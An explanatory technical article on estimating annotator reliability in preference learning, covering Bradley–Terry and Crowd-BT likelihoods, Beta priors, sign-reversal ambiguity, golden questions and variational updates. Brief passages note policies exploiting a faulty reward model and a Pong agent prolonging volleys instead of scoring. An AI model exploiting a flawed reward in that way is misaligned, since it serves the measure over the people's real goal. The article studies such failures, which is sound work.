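# Beta priors and variational inference for the reliability of human feedback in preference learning

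## Learning from human comparisons, and what a Beta distribution expresses

Preference learning trains an AI system on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits goals that people recognize when they see them but struggle to write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a backflip by a simulated robot. For language models, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some judgements are wrong, and some contradict each other. One response is to treat the probability that a judgement is correct as unknown, express uncertainty about it with a Beta distribution, and estimate it along with everything else the system learns. Researchers also use Beta distributions for other quantities, such as the probability that people prefer one particular output to another, or the rate at which an output beats an average rival, and the three are easy to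 confuse.

### From comparisons to a policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots whose true score they hid from the agent. A network called the policy chooses the agent's actions. A program cuts pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, the annotator, who picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them. Each pair is a comparison, and the recorded answer is its label. A second network, the reward model, assigns a number to every moment of behaviour and is trained until the clips people preferred tend to have the higher totals. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy to collect more of this predicted reward. The program cuts new pairs from the changed policy's behaviour,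 and the cycle repeats.

This takes relatively little human work. With 700 labels per task, the simulated robots nearly matched the results of training on the true score, and the backflip took 900 comparisons and under an hour. But people have to keep providing comparisons throughout training. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, and kept up extremely long volleys. The labels covered only the agent's early play, so the reward model captured only part of the goal.

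With language models, the pair is two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers fine-tune the model on good example answers, fit a reward model to comparisons, and then train the policy to raise its predicted reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model. Without the penalty, training can push the policy towards answers that score well only because the reward model is faulty. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two distributions q and p is the average of log(q/p) over draws from q. It is zero when the two agree and grows when q puts probability where p has little. Swapping q and p generally changes its value.

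### The Bradley–Terry model

To fit a reward model one needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options and σ is the logistic function. If A has reward 3 and B has reward 2, the difference is 1 and the probability of preferring A is 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.50 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so rewards of 103 and 102 would also give 0.73, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

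For each comparison, Δ denotes the reward of the option labeled better minus the reward of the other option. The log-likelihood of a set of labels is the sum of log σ(Δ) over all comparisons, and fitting the reward model means maximizing that sum. Training code usually minimizes the negative, so each label contributes a loss of −log σ(Δ). If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, a label for A adds 0.31 to the loss and a label for B adds 1.31.

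Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dropped the separate reward model. If a policy is the best solution to the penalized problem, an answer's reward equals β times the log of the ratio between its probability under that policy and its probability under the starting model, plus a constant for each prompt. (This β is the weight of the penalty and is unrelated to the Beta distribution.) The constant cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so one can substitute the expression for Δ and fit the language model to the labels directly. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, therefore needs no reinforcement learning, but it keeps the Bradley–Terry model and the same loss.

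### What the loss does with a wrong label

The loss −log σ(Δ) does not depend on who gave the label or how carefully. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *RE-PO* that an accidental misclick therefore enters training with the same weight as a deliberate judgement. A label pulls on the reward difference with strength 1 − σ(Δ), which is about 0.05 when the model already agrees with the label by a margin of 3, and about 0.95 when it disagrees by the same margin. This weighting is desirable when the label is right, because training then concentrates on the model's mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of DPO without it could make the language model degenerate. But when the label is wrong and the model is right, the wrong label pulls about twenty times as hard at this margin as a correct one would.

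Asking several people about each pair does not by itself solve the problem. Standard training treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote because developers keep only the majority's choice (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*). Keeping all five votes should help, because the likelihood of a 3–2 split peaks at a preference probability of 0.6, a reward difference of about 0.41, whereas the likelihood of a 5–0 vote keeps rising as the difference grows. However, when Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained reward models both on majority choices and on all the votes in *Diverging Preferences*, even the models trained on all the votes scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs on which people agreed.

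How label errors arise affects how they can be corrected. The simplest error is a slip, where an annotator knows which output is better but records the other. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people slip at some constant rate however obvious the choice, so they assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those random answers are still correct, so the probability of any label is at most 95%. They set the 10% rate by hand and used it for every annotator, whereas later likelihoods that account for label errors include a separate accuracy to be estimated for each annotator.

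Low effort produces many errors, concentrated among particular annotators. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model low effort as a mixture in which the annotator judges properly with some probability and otherwise picks at random. Dataset builders do encounter such annotators. For example, the team behind the Community Alignment dataset removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality or performance checks (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

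An attentive annotator may also lack the knowledge to judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people who labelled without a language model to help check facts matched a trusted set of labels less often than a combination of language models and human curation did, particularly on tasks with objective answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a related fault, the preference for answers that are fluent but wrong. Annotators who lack the relevant knowledge tend to err in the same direction, so collecting more labels from the same pool does little to cancel their errors.

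Annotators also disagree because their preferences differ, which is not an error. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair, and annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers coded samples of these pairs by hand and found that answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, and mistakes in the answers in only 14% and 24%. Such coding probably undercounts misclicks, since a difference in length can seem to explain a disagreement that a misclick caused. Still, these findings make it doubtful that a much-repeated estimate, which Cao and colleagues cite from earlier work, is an error rate. It holds that 20% to 40% of preference pairs may be "corrupted or inconsistent", but a good part of the inconsistency may reflect taste. Experts disagree too, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026)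 traces disagreement among mental-health experts to different clinical philosophies.

People also contradict themselves. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, report an annotator who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They take this as a sign that the person had no preference to report. Inattention would also explain it, and the two are hard to distinguish from the labels alone, though Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks.

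### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a company wants to know how often an annotator is right. It can mix in golden questions, which are comparisons whose answers it already knows. The annotator's accuracy, η, is a number between 0 and 1. Before the check, the company has only some idea of η, perhaps from people it hired earlier. A prior is a probability distribution over η that expresses this idea.

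The Beta distribution is a convenient choice. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to η^(a−1) × (1−η)^(b−1) and a mean of a/(a+b), and one can think of a and b as counts of earlier right and wrong answers. Say the company starts with Beta(8, 2), whose mean is 0.80. The annotator then gets 6 golden questions right and 4 wrong. If η were the true accuracy, the probability of that result would be proportional to η^6 × (1−η)^4. This is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution that expresses what the company should think after the check:

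η^7 (1−η)^1 × η^6 (1−η)^4 = η^13 (1−η)^5.

The right-hand side is the density of Beta(14, 6), apart from a constant factor. Its mean is 14/20, so the estimate of the annotator's accuracy has fallen from 0.80 to 0.70. Dogucu's *The Beta-Binomial Model* derives the general rule that x right answers out of n turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + x, b + n − x). Updating therefore needs only addition. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family, as it does here.

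The new mean lies exactly halfway between the prior mean of 0.80 and the 0.60 that the annotator scored, because ten prior counts met ten answers. The sum a + b, the concentration, sets this balance. Beta(80, 20) has the same mean as Beta(8, 2) but ten times the concentration, and the same ten answers hardly move it:

| Prior | Mean | Standard deviation | After 6 right and 4 wrong | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
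| Beta(1, 1), all values equally likely | 0.50 | 0.29 | Beta(7, 5) | 0.58 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.12 | Beta(14, 6) | 0.70 |
| Beta(80, 20) | 0.80 | 0.04 | Beta(86, 24) | 0.78 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from prior to posterior, which measures how much the distribution changed, is 0.46 for Beta(8, 2) and 0.11 for Beta(80, 20), using natural logarithms.

Beta(80, 20) is a reasonable prior if the company has evidence equivalent to a hundred checked answers. Without that evidence, the prior would overrate a poor annotator for a long time. If the annotator gets 60% of golden questions right, it takes a hundred of them to bring the posterior mean down to 0.70. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using from a few tens up to a hundred golden questions, which should have certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In a test with 90 annotators, such questions separated careful from careless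 people better than explicit instructions such as "select the first option" did. But people find pairs with certain answers easier to judge, so accuracy on golden questions probably overstates accuracy on close calls.

### Random labels and missing knowledge

Even if the company knew that η was exactly 0.7, the next label would still be wrong with probability 0.3, however many more golden questions it asked. This randomness in the label is called aleatoric uncertainty. The company's uncertainty about η itself is called epistemic uncertainty. After ten questions, it is measured by the standard deviation of Beta(14, 6), which is 0.10, and it shrinks as answers accumulate.

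Beta(8, 2) and Beta(80, 20) both give a probability of 0.80 that the annotator gets the next question right, because that probability depends only on the mean. The concentration matters for longer-term decisions, such as whether to spend money on more golden questions for this annotator.

Labels on the same pair can differ even when no annotator makes a mistake. One prompt in the data of Zhang and colleagues asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. Readers may well split evenly between them. If they do, the pair's preference probability, written z, is one half, and more labels would only make that estimate more certain. An annotator who guesses also produces labels that look like coin flips, but does so on every pair. Distinguishing a contested pair from a guessing annotator therefore requires several people's labels on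 that pair and the same people's labels on other pairs.

Christiano and colleagues handled the two kinds of uncertainty separately. To account for randomness in the labels, they assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time. To account for ignorance, they trained three reward models on different random resamples of the labels and asked annotators to label the pairs on which the models disagreed most, since those labels should be the most informative. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

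Counting right and wrong answers works only when the correct answers are known. In an ordinary comparison the correct answer is unknown, so the likelihood of a label has to cover both the case where the label is correct and the case where it is not. Multiplying a Beta prior by many of these two-part terms no longer gives a single Beta distribution, so the posterior can't be found by adding counts to the prior's parameters. Variational inference replaces the exact posterior with the closest member of a simpler family, which it finds by maximizing the evidence lower bound.

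## A preference model in which each label may be wrong

A likelihood that allows for mistakes must include the probability that an annotator makes one. Researchers have given Beta distributions to this probability and to two others, and the three can have quite different values for the same pair.

The preference probability, z, describes a pair of answers, the win rate describes a single answer, and accuracy, η, describes an annotator and carries over from pair to pair. If 60% of careful readers would prefer answer A to answer B, then z is 0.6 for that pair. Some reward models output a Beta distribution over z. If readers would also prefer A to three other answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, then A's average win rate against the four answers is 0.75. A Beta prior on win rates can help to train a risk-averse policy. If the annotator who labels the pair has an accuracy of 0.9, then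 nine in ten of that annotator's labels match the error-free label.

If an annotator has an accuracy of 0.9 and careful readers prefer A with probability z = 0.6, the annotator picks A with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. An annotator who never errs would pick A equally often on a pair with z = 0.58, as would an annotator with an accuracy of 0.58 on a pair where all careful readers prefer A. A Beta distribution fitted to many such labels on this one pair would therefore concentrate near 0.58, rather than near the accuracy of 0.9 or the preference probability of 0.6. The rest of this section concerns accuracy.

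### The likelihood of a label

Under the Bradley–Terry model, an error-free label would favour the option that the recorded label calls better with probability σ(Δ), and the other option with probability σ(−Δ). The recorded label can arise in two ways. Either an error-free label would have been the same and the annotator got it right, which has probability ησ(Δ), or an error-free label would have been the opposite and the annotator got it wrong, which has probability (1−η)σ(−Δ). Adding the two gives

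p(label) = ησ(Δ) + (1−η)σ(−Δ).

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) introduced this likelihood for comparisons, with a separate η_k for each annotator k, and named the method Crowd-BT. Setting η = 1 gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. With η = 0.5 the probability is 0.5 whatever the rewards are, so the labels of someone who always guesses add only a constant to the log-likelihood, as *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019) also notes. With η = 0 the model treats each label as the opposite label from a perfect annotator, so someone who is always wrong, perhaps because they misread the instructions, is as informative as someone who is always right.

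Two earlier error models are special cases of this one. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random, which gives a probability of 0.9σ(Δ) + 0.05, the same as setting η to 0.95 for everyone. In the low-effort model of Liu and colleagues, an annotator who judges properly with probability θ has an accuracy of (1+θ)/2, so someone who judges properly 80% of the time has an accuracy of 0.9. Since θ cannot be negative, the low-effort model cannot represent people who are wrong more often than right.

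All these versions assume that a given annotator errs equally often on every pair, although people presumably make fewer mistakes on obvious ones.

### How hard a label pulls

The derivative of σ(Δ) is σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), and the derivative of σ(−Δ) is the negative of that. The derivative of p(label) is therefore (2η−1)σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), and dividing by p(label) gives the gradient of the log-likelihood:

(2η−1) σ(Δ) σ(−Δ) / p(label).

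With η = 1, the gradient reduces to 1 − σ(Δ), as in standard training. If η = 0.9 and a label contradicts the reward model by a margin of 4, then Δ = −4, σ(−4) is 0.018 and σ(4) is 0.982. The probability of the label is 0.9 × 0.018 + 0.1 × 0.982 = 0.114, most of which comes from the possibility that the label is a mistake. The gradient is 0.8 × 0.018 × 0.982 / 0.114, or about 0.12, compared with 0.98 under plain Bradley–Terry.

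The gradient also equals w − σ(Δ), where w = ησ(Δ)/p(label) is the label confidence, the probability that the label is correct given the rewards and the annotator's accuracy. Plain Bradley–Terry amounts to setting w to 1 for every label.

| Δ | Pull, plain Bradley–Terry | Pull, η = 0.9 | Label confidence w, η = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
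| −1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

For this annotator, a label's pull peaks at 0.5, when the model gives the label a probability of 0.25, and falls towards zero as that probability drops further. At a margin of 3, a wrong label now pulls about six times as hard as a correct one, instead of twenty times. The ratio stays below η/(1−η) = 9 at any margin.

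This protection also weakens correct labels when the reward model strongly favors the wrong response. A correct label on such a pair has a pull of only 0.12, because the formula treats it the same way as a misclick. This matters little early in training, when rewards are close together and every label has a pull of about 0.4. It matters more when training starts from a model that already has strong and mistaken preferences.

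### A Beta prior on accuracy

Accuracy is rarely known in advance. Suppose the prior on η is Beta(8, 2), with mean 0.80, and the annotator gives one label to which the reward model assigns probability 0.7. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

η^7 (1−η) × [0.7η + 0.3(1−η)] = 0.7 η^8 (1−η) + 0.3 η^7 (1−η)^2.

The right-hand side is a mixture of two Beta distributions. Beta(9, 2) is the posterior if the label was correct, and Beta(8, 3) is the posterior if it was wrong. The prior gives any label a 0.8 chance of being correct, so the weights are proportional to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Dividing by their total, 0.62, gives weights of 0.90 and 0.10. The component means are 0.818 and 0.727, so the posterior mean is 0.809.

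A correct answer to a golden question would have given Beta(9, 2) directly and raised the mean to 0.818, about twice the change. If the reward model had given the label a probability of 0.5, the mean would have stayed at 0.80, because such a label gives no evidence about the annotator's reliability. The contradictory label from the earlier example, with Δ = −4, would have lowered the mean to 0.73. In effect, the pairs on which the reward model is confident serve as golden questions whose answers are only as accurate as the reward model.

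Each of n labels can be right or wrong, which gives 2^n combinations. With the rewards held fixed, however, every combination with j correct labels gives the same component, Beta(8 + j, 2 + n − j), so there are only n + 1 different components. Their weights can be computed quickly, one label at a time. Before accounting for the prior, the probability of j correct labels so far is the probability of j − 1 correct among the earlier labels times σ(Δ) for the new label, plus the probability of j correct among the earlier labels times σ(−Δ). For one annotator and known rewards, the exact posterior is therefore easy to compute without variational inference.

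Learning the rewards and the accuracies together makes exact inference difficult. Whether a label was correct depends on the rewards, and the rewards are inferred from every annotator's labels, so the annotators' posteriors are no longer independent. The 2^n terms also no longer group into n + 1 components. That grouping worked because 0.7 and 0.3 were constants. When they are functions of unknown rewards, two different sets of j correct labels imply different rewards, so their terms can't be combined. Each term would then need its own integral over all the rewards, or over all the weights of a neural network, and products of logistic functions generally have no closed-form integral under the usual priors.

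### Reversed rewards fit equally well

Learning the rewards and reliabilities together creates another problem, which better computation does not solve. Reversing the sign of every reward, so that each Δ becomes −Δ, and replacing every η with 1 − η swaps the two terms of the likelihood and leaves their sum unchanged. Annotators who are right 80% of the time about one set of rewards therefore produce labels with the same probabilities as annotators who are right 20% of the time about the opposite rewards. More labels of the same kind cannot distinguish these cases, and a policy trained on the reversed rewards would learn to produce the answers people like least.

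The reversal must apply to every annotator at once. If nine annotators agree and a tenth keeps contradicting them, the tenth has an accuracy below one half in one solution and is the only annotator above one half in the other.

A prior with a mean above one half breaks the tie. The density of Beta(8, 2) at η = 0.8 is 4^6 = 4,096 times its density at 0.2. In general, the ratio of the Beta(a, b) density at η to its density at 1 − η is (η/(1−η))^(a−b), and the ratios for different annotators multiply. For a symmetric prior such as Beta(1, 1), the ratio is 1 and the tie remains.

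Golden questions, whose correct answers are already known, can also determine the direction of the rewards. If an annotator whose accuracy is either 0.8 or 0.2 gets eight out of ten right, the answers favour 0.8 by a factor of 4^6, the same factor as a Beta(8, 2) prior. But if the annotators are wrong most of the time, golden questions will reveal it, while the prior will favour the reversed rewards as strongly as it would otherwise have favoured the right ones. Because the whole dataset shares one direction, the golden answers can come from several annotators, and far fewer are needed than for measuring each person's accuracy.

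The same ambiguity appears in a different model of unreliable annotators, which *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) sets beside the Crowd-BT likelihood. This model gives a label the probability σ(αΔ), where Δ is the reward difference and α is a rationality coefficient that sets how closely an annotator's choices follow it. An annotator with a negative α consistently prefers the worse option. Reversing the signs of all the rewards and every α leaves the fit unchanged. To settle the direction, Hosseini and colleagues rely on reliable annotators outnumbering adversarial ones, and their method found the right direction in about 99% of the synthetic settings where that held. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) uses a similar coefficient, whose size gives a user's accuracy and whose sign shows whether the user is adversarial.

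The rationality coefficient α does not limit the influence of implausible labels as η does. The gradient of a label's log-likelihood with respect to Δ is ασ(−αΔ), which rises towards α as the label contradicts the rewards more strongly. With α = 0.5 and Δ = −4 it is 0.44, compared with 0.12 for an annotator with η = 0.9. A person whose α is 0.5 makes many mistakes on close pairs but hardly any on very unequal ones, so a strong contradiction still counts as evidence that the rewards are wrong, and the Crowd-BT likelihood is a better model of misclicks.

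### What Crowd-BT showed

Chen and colleagues wanted to rank a fixed set of items from cheap crowdsourced labels. Each item has its own score, which serves as the reward, and no neural network is involved. The basic version of Crowd-BT has no prior on accuracy. It maximizes the log-likelihood by alternately adjusting the scores with the accuracies fixed and the accuracies with the scores fixed. A small penalty keeps the scores finite by treating every item as if it had won once and lost once against an imaginary extra item. The penalty is the same for a ranking and its reverse, so the starting point determines which of the two the method reaches. Usually η starts at 1 for every labeler, which makes the first round an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

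In their main simulation, 100 annotators gave 4,000 labels on 400 pairs drawn from 100 items, or ten labels per pair. The researchers drew the annotators' true accuracies from various Beta distributions and measured the share of item pairs that each method ordered correctly, where guessing would score 0.5 on average. They also tried starting each η at the annotator's score on five golden pairs.

| True accuracies | Mean | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, start at η = 1 | Crowd-BT, start from five golden pairs |
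|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(10, 1) | 0.91 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| Beta(5, 1) | 0.83 | 0.890 | 0.918 | 0.917 |
| Beta(2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.800 | 0.869 | 0.869 |
| Beta(2, 2) | 0.50 | 0.542 | 0.849 | 0.850 |
| Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 0.171 | 0.109 | 0.897 |
| Beta(1, 5) | 0.17 | 0.144 | 0.122 | 0.878 |

The bottom two rows show the effect of the sign symmetry. Reversing a ranking that scores 0.122 gives one that scores 0.878, exactly the golden start's score, and the match in the row above is nearly as close. Crowd-BT had found an accurate ranking but in reverse order. Five golden pairs give a very rough estimate of anyone's accuracy, but they were enough to fix the direction. In the Beta(2, 2) row, the start at η = 1 probably succeeded by luck, because the Bradley–Terry fit it began from scored slightly above 0.5.

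The gain over Bradley–Terry is 2 or 3 points with good annotators and 7 points when the mean accuracy is 0.67. In another simulation, with true accuracies drawn from Beta(2, 1), each of 4,000 pairs had one label. Crowd-BT scored 0.955 against 0.849 for Bradley–Terry, and its estimates of the annotators' accuracies correlated at 0.956 with the true values. The method therefore doesn't need several labels per pair, because the shared scores connect annotators who never saw the same pair. These simulations favor the method in one respect, because the simulated annotators reported the true order with probability η even when two items were almost equal, so there were no pairs on which careful people would disagree.

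The second version of Crowd-BT is Bayesian and processes one label at a time. It puts a normal prior on each score and a Beta prior on each accuracy. After each label, it replaces the exact posterior for η with the single Beta distribution that has the same mean and variance. In the worked example above, the mixture of Beta(9, 2) and Beta(8, 3) becomes Beta(8.43, 1.98). The concentration rises from 10 to 10.41, so the label counts for about two fifths of a golden question. Chen and colleagues call this a variational approximation, although matching the mean and variance differs from maximizing the evidence lower bound. The preferred item's mean score rises by the score's variance times w − σ(Δ), the gradient derived earlier, with the Beta distribution's mean in place of η.

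This version also chooses which annotator to ask about which pair. It picks the combination whose answer should change the distributions most, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and multiplies the part due to the annotator's accuracy by a weight γ. With γ = 0, learning who is reliable doesn't count toward the choice. In simulation, the ranking then improved quickly but later got worse, as bad annotators received many of the questions.

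Here a confident but wrong prior did harm because it broke the tie in the wrong direction. With a Beta(10, 1) prior, which has a mean of 0.91, and a true mean accuracy of 0.33, the ranking score averaged over the run was between 0.20 and 0.25 for every γ the researchers report. With priors based on five golden pairs, it was between 0.79 and 0.83.

Results on real labels were more modest. On the platform CrowdFlower, 624 people compared passages from 491 documents and said which was harder to read, giving 12,728 labels. Experts had already graded the documents' difficulty from 1 to 12. At its best penalty weight, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for Bradley–Terry at the same weight and 66.9% for a version of Bradley–Terry that first took a majority vote on each pair. The annotators were known to be fairly good, which left few errors to correct.

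Crowd-BT estimated an accuracy of exactly 1 for about half of these annotators. Each could give at most 40 labels and the average was about 20, so such an estimate is weak evidence that an annotator is never wrong. A Beta prior keeps the posterior mean below 1. An annotator who answers all 20 golden questions correctly has a maximum-likelihood accuracy of 1, but a posterior mean of 0.93 under Beta(8, 2).

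Choosing the questions saved many labels. The Bayesian version needed 1,400 labels with γ = 5 and 1,850 with γ = 0 to reach 98% of the best score of any online method, while random selection needed 7,250. The paper's headline figure is 90% of the best accuracy for 3% of the labelling cost, but that accuracy is only about 0.62, and a random ranking scores 0.5.

### Finding golden questions

When no expert can supply the answers to golden questions, Chen and colleagues suggest using pairs that more than ten annotators have labelled with at least 90% agreement. Liu and colleagues use an existing reward model to select the pairs on which its preference probability is most extreme, and recommend that human experts then filter them. On most of the six preference datasets they checked, the model's preference matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs on which it was most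 confident.

Comparing annotators with each other or with an existing reward model can identify a careless individual. But agreement among annotators can't reveal that most of them are wrong, because they would agree on wrong answers. The reward model has the same weakness if its training data contained the same errors. Determining the direction of the rewards requires answers from a source that doesn't share the annotators' mistakes.

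Liu and colleagues found an advantage for golden questions over explicit instructions, but it could be due to chance because the study had so few people and questions. Each person labelled seven ordinary pairs and two test items, which were either both disguised golden questions or both explicit instructions. Among people who saw the golden questions, those who got both right matched the reference answer on 92.2% of ordinary pairs, and the rest on 81.1%. With explicit instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was therefore 11 points for golden questions and 7 for explicit instructions.

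Companies may also tie pay to golden questions, which changes how people behave. Liu and colleagues analyse a bonus for passing a test of n golden questions. If effort were fixed, the chance of a misleading result would fall exponentially as n grows. But an annotator who is almost sure to pass can reduce effort until passing is no longer almost certain. When the company sets the test to keep effort at the level it wants, the variance of the result falls only about as fast as 1/√(n log n). An accuracy measured under one payment scheme may therefore be a poor prior for work under another.

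### Starting values and a Beta(10, 2) prior

*E3mo-Bench* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI models understand emotion in video, uses a Beta prior on reliability. Its reference scores come from 35,639 human judgements about which of two videos ranks higher on a scale such as how positive the emotion is. Annotators could also call the two similar. The preference model gives an outcome the probability ηp + (1−η)/3, where η is the reliability and p is the outcome's probability under an extension of Bradley–Terry that allows ties. The second term assumes that an annotator who isn't following the scores picks one of the three outcomes at random.

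Although Gao and colleagues cite Crowd-BT, their η is closer to the θ of the low-effort model. It is the probability that a person judges properly, so someone with η = 0 guesses, whereas in Crowd-BT such a person is always wrong. No change in η can therefore offset a reversal of the scores, and the sign symmetry disappears. The model also can't learn from people who are consistently wrong, and can at best ignore their labels.

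The prior on η is Beta(10, 2), with a mean of 0.83. Gao and colleagues estimate the single most probable value of η instead of a full posterior, so the prior has the same effect as observing nine proper judgements and one guess. They chose it to keep estimates based on few labels from going to 0 or 1. To check the procedure on one of the six scales, they hid about 95% of the scores that a panel of 15 volunteers had given directly. The scores recovered from comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the hidden ones. This supports the procedure as a whole, but the experiments don't compare results with and without the Beta prior, so its own contribution is unknown.

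They start every η at 0.5, which is harmless in their model because a person who judges properly half the time still provides information. In the Crowd-BT likelihood, the same start would be a mistake because the factor 2η − 1 is then zero and the rewards get no gradient from the data. The accuracies get a gradient only from pairs with unequal rewards, so if all rewards start out equal, neither the rewards nor the accuracies change. Direct preference optimization begins with equal rewards, since the policy is identical to the starting model and every Δ is zero. Cao and colleagues, who train language models with the Crowd-BT likelihood, allow starting values from 0.5 to 1. Training would never leave the starting point at exactly 0.5, but the lowest value they report testing is 0.55.

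If the reward network starts with random weights, its rewards instead differ slightly by chance. Each η first moves to whichever side of one half fits these differences, and the fit can end up reversed. A prior such as Beta(10, 2) helps in both cases because it pushes every η above one half, and the rewards then begin to follow the labels.

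## Inferring accuracy and true preferences by alternating updates

If one knew the true preference in every comparison, each comparison would be a golden question, and one could estimate each annotator's accuracy by adding their counts of right and wrong answers to the prior. One could likewise use Bayes' rule to infer the true preferences from known accuracies. Since neither is known, one can guess the preferences, estimate the accuracies from the guesses, use the accuracies to improve the guesses, and repeat. Variational inference supplies the formulas for both steps. Researchers developed most of these methods for crowdsourced questions with a right answer, such as which of two bird species a photo shows. In that work, the right answer takes the place of the true preference, and there is often no reward model.

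### The evidence lower bound

Let y stand for all the labels, t for the true preferences (the options that error-free labels would favour) and η for the annotators' accuracies, and hold the rewards fixed for now. The likelihood p(y) equals the joint probability p(y, t, η) divided by the posterior p(t, η | y). Take logarithms, subtract and add log q(t, η) for any distribution q, and average over draws from q:

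log p(y) = E_q[log p(y, t, η) − log q(t, η)] + E_q[log q(t, η) − log p(t, η | y)].

Traganitis and Giannakis (2020) start from this split in *Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Constraints*. The second term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q and the exact posterior, which is never negative. The first term, the evidence lower bound (ELBO), therefore cannot exceed log p(y). Since log p(y) does not depend on q, raising the bound lowers the divergence by the same amount. The bound contains only the joint probability, a product of simple factors, so one can look for the q closest to the posterior without computing the posterior.

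If q treats preferences and accuracies as independent, the bound becomes

ELBO = E_q[log p(y | t, η)] − KL(q(t) ‖ p(t)) − KL(q(η) ‖ p(η)).

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022) use this form in *Robust Deep Learning from Crowds with Belief Propagation*, where an image classifier supplies p(t). In preference learning, the reward model can supply it, giving option A the probability σ(d), where d = r(A) − r(B). The first term is high when q explains the labels well, and the other two penalize q for departing from the reward model and from the Beta prior.

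Suppose there is a single label, the two rewards are equal and the prior on accuracy is Beta(8, 2). The label has probability 0.5, so log p(y) is −0.693. The best q that treats the preference and the accuracy as independent gives a lower bound of −0.742. The independence assumption causes the gap of 0.049, because in the exact posterior the label is more likely to be correct when the annotator is more accurate.

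### The two updates

The mean-field approximation gives every true preference and every accuracy its own independent factor in q. With the other factors fixed, the bound is highest when the logarithm of the remaining factor equals the average of log p(y, t, η) under the fixed factors, plus a constant.

For one comparison, log p(y, t, η) contains log σ(d) if the true preference is A and log σ(−d) if it is B, and these differ by exactly d. Each label also contributes log η_k if it matches the true preference and log(1 − η_k) if it does not. When η_k follows Beta(a_k, b_k), the averages of these two logarithms are ψ(a_k) − ψ(a_k + b_k) and ψ(b_k) − ψ(a_k + b_k). Here ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For large x it is close to log x, and for whole numbers m < n the difference ψ(n) − ψ(m) is 1/m + … + 1/(n−1). Subtracting the case for B from the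 case for A gives the preference update:

log-odds that A is truly preferred = d + Σ_k ±[ψ(a_k) − ψ(b_k)],

with a plus for every vote for A and a minus for every vote for B. The reward model thus acts like one more voter.

For one annotator, log p(y, t, η) contains log η_k once for every matching label and log(1 − η_k) once for every other. Averaging over the uncertain preferences turns these counts into expected counts. Adding the prior Beta(a, b) gives the accuracy update:

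η_k ~ Beta(a + expected agreements, b + expected disagreements).

A label that is right with probability 0.9 adds 0.9 to the first parameter of the Beta distribution q(η_k) and 0.1 to the second. The Beta form follows from the conjugate prior and doesn't have to be assumed. Traganitis and Giannakis note that the same updates can handle golden questions, which have known answers, if the probability of the known answer is fixed at 1.

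Neither update can lower the bound, so the alternation converges, though possibly to a local maximum. If the rewards are also being learned, a third step updates them. The derivative of the bound with respect to d is q(A) − σ(d), which has the same form as the gradient w − σ(Δ) derived earlier, so the reward model trains on inferred probabilities instead of raw labels. On a pair with only one label, the log-odds that the label is right are Δ + ψ(a_k) − ψ(b_k). If the annotator's accuracy η were known, they would be Δ + log(η/(1−η)).

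### Two rounds by hand

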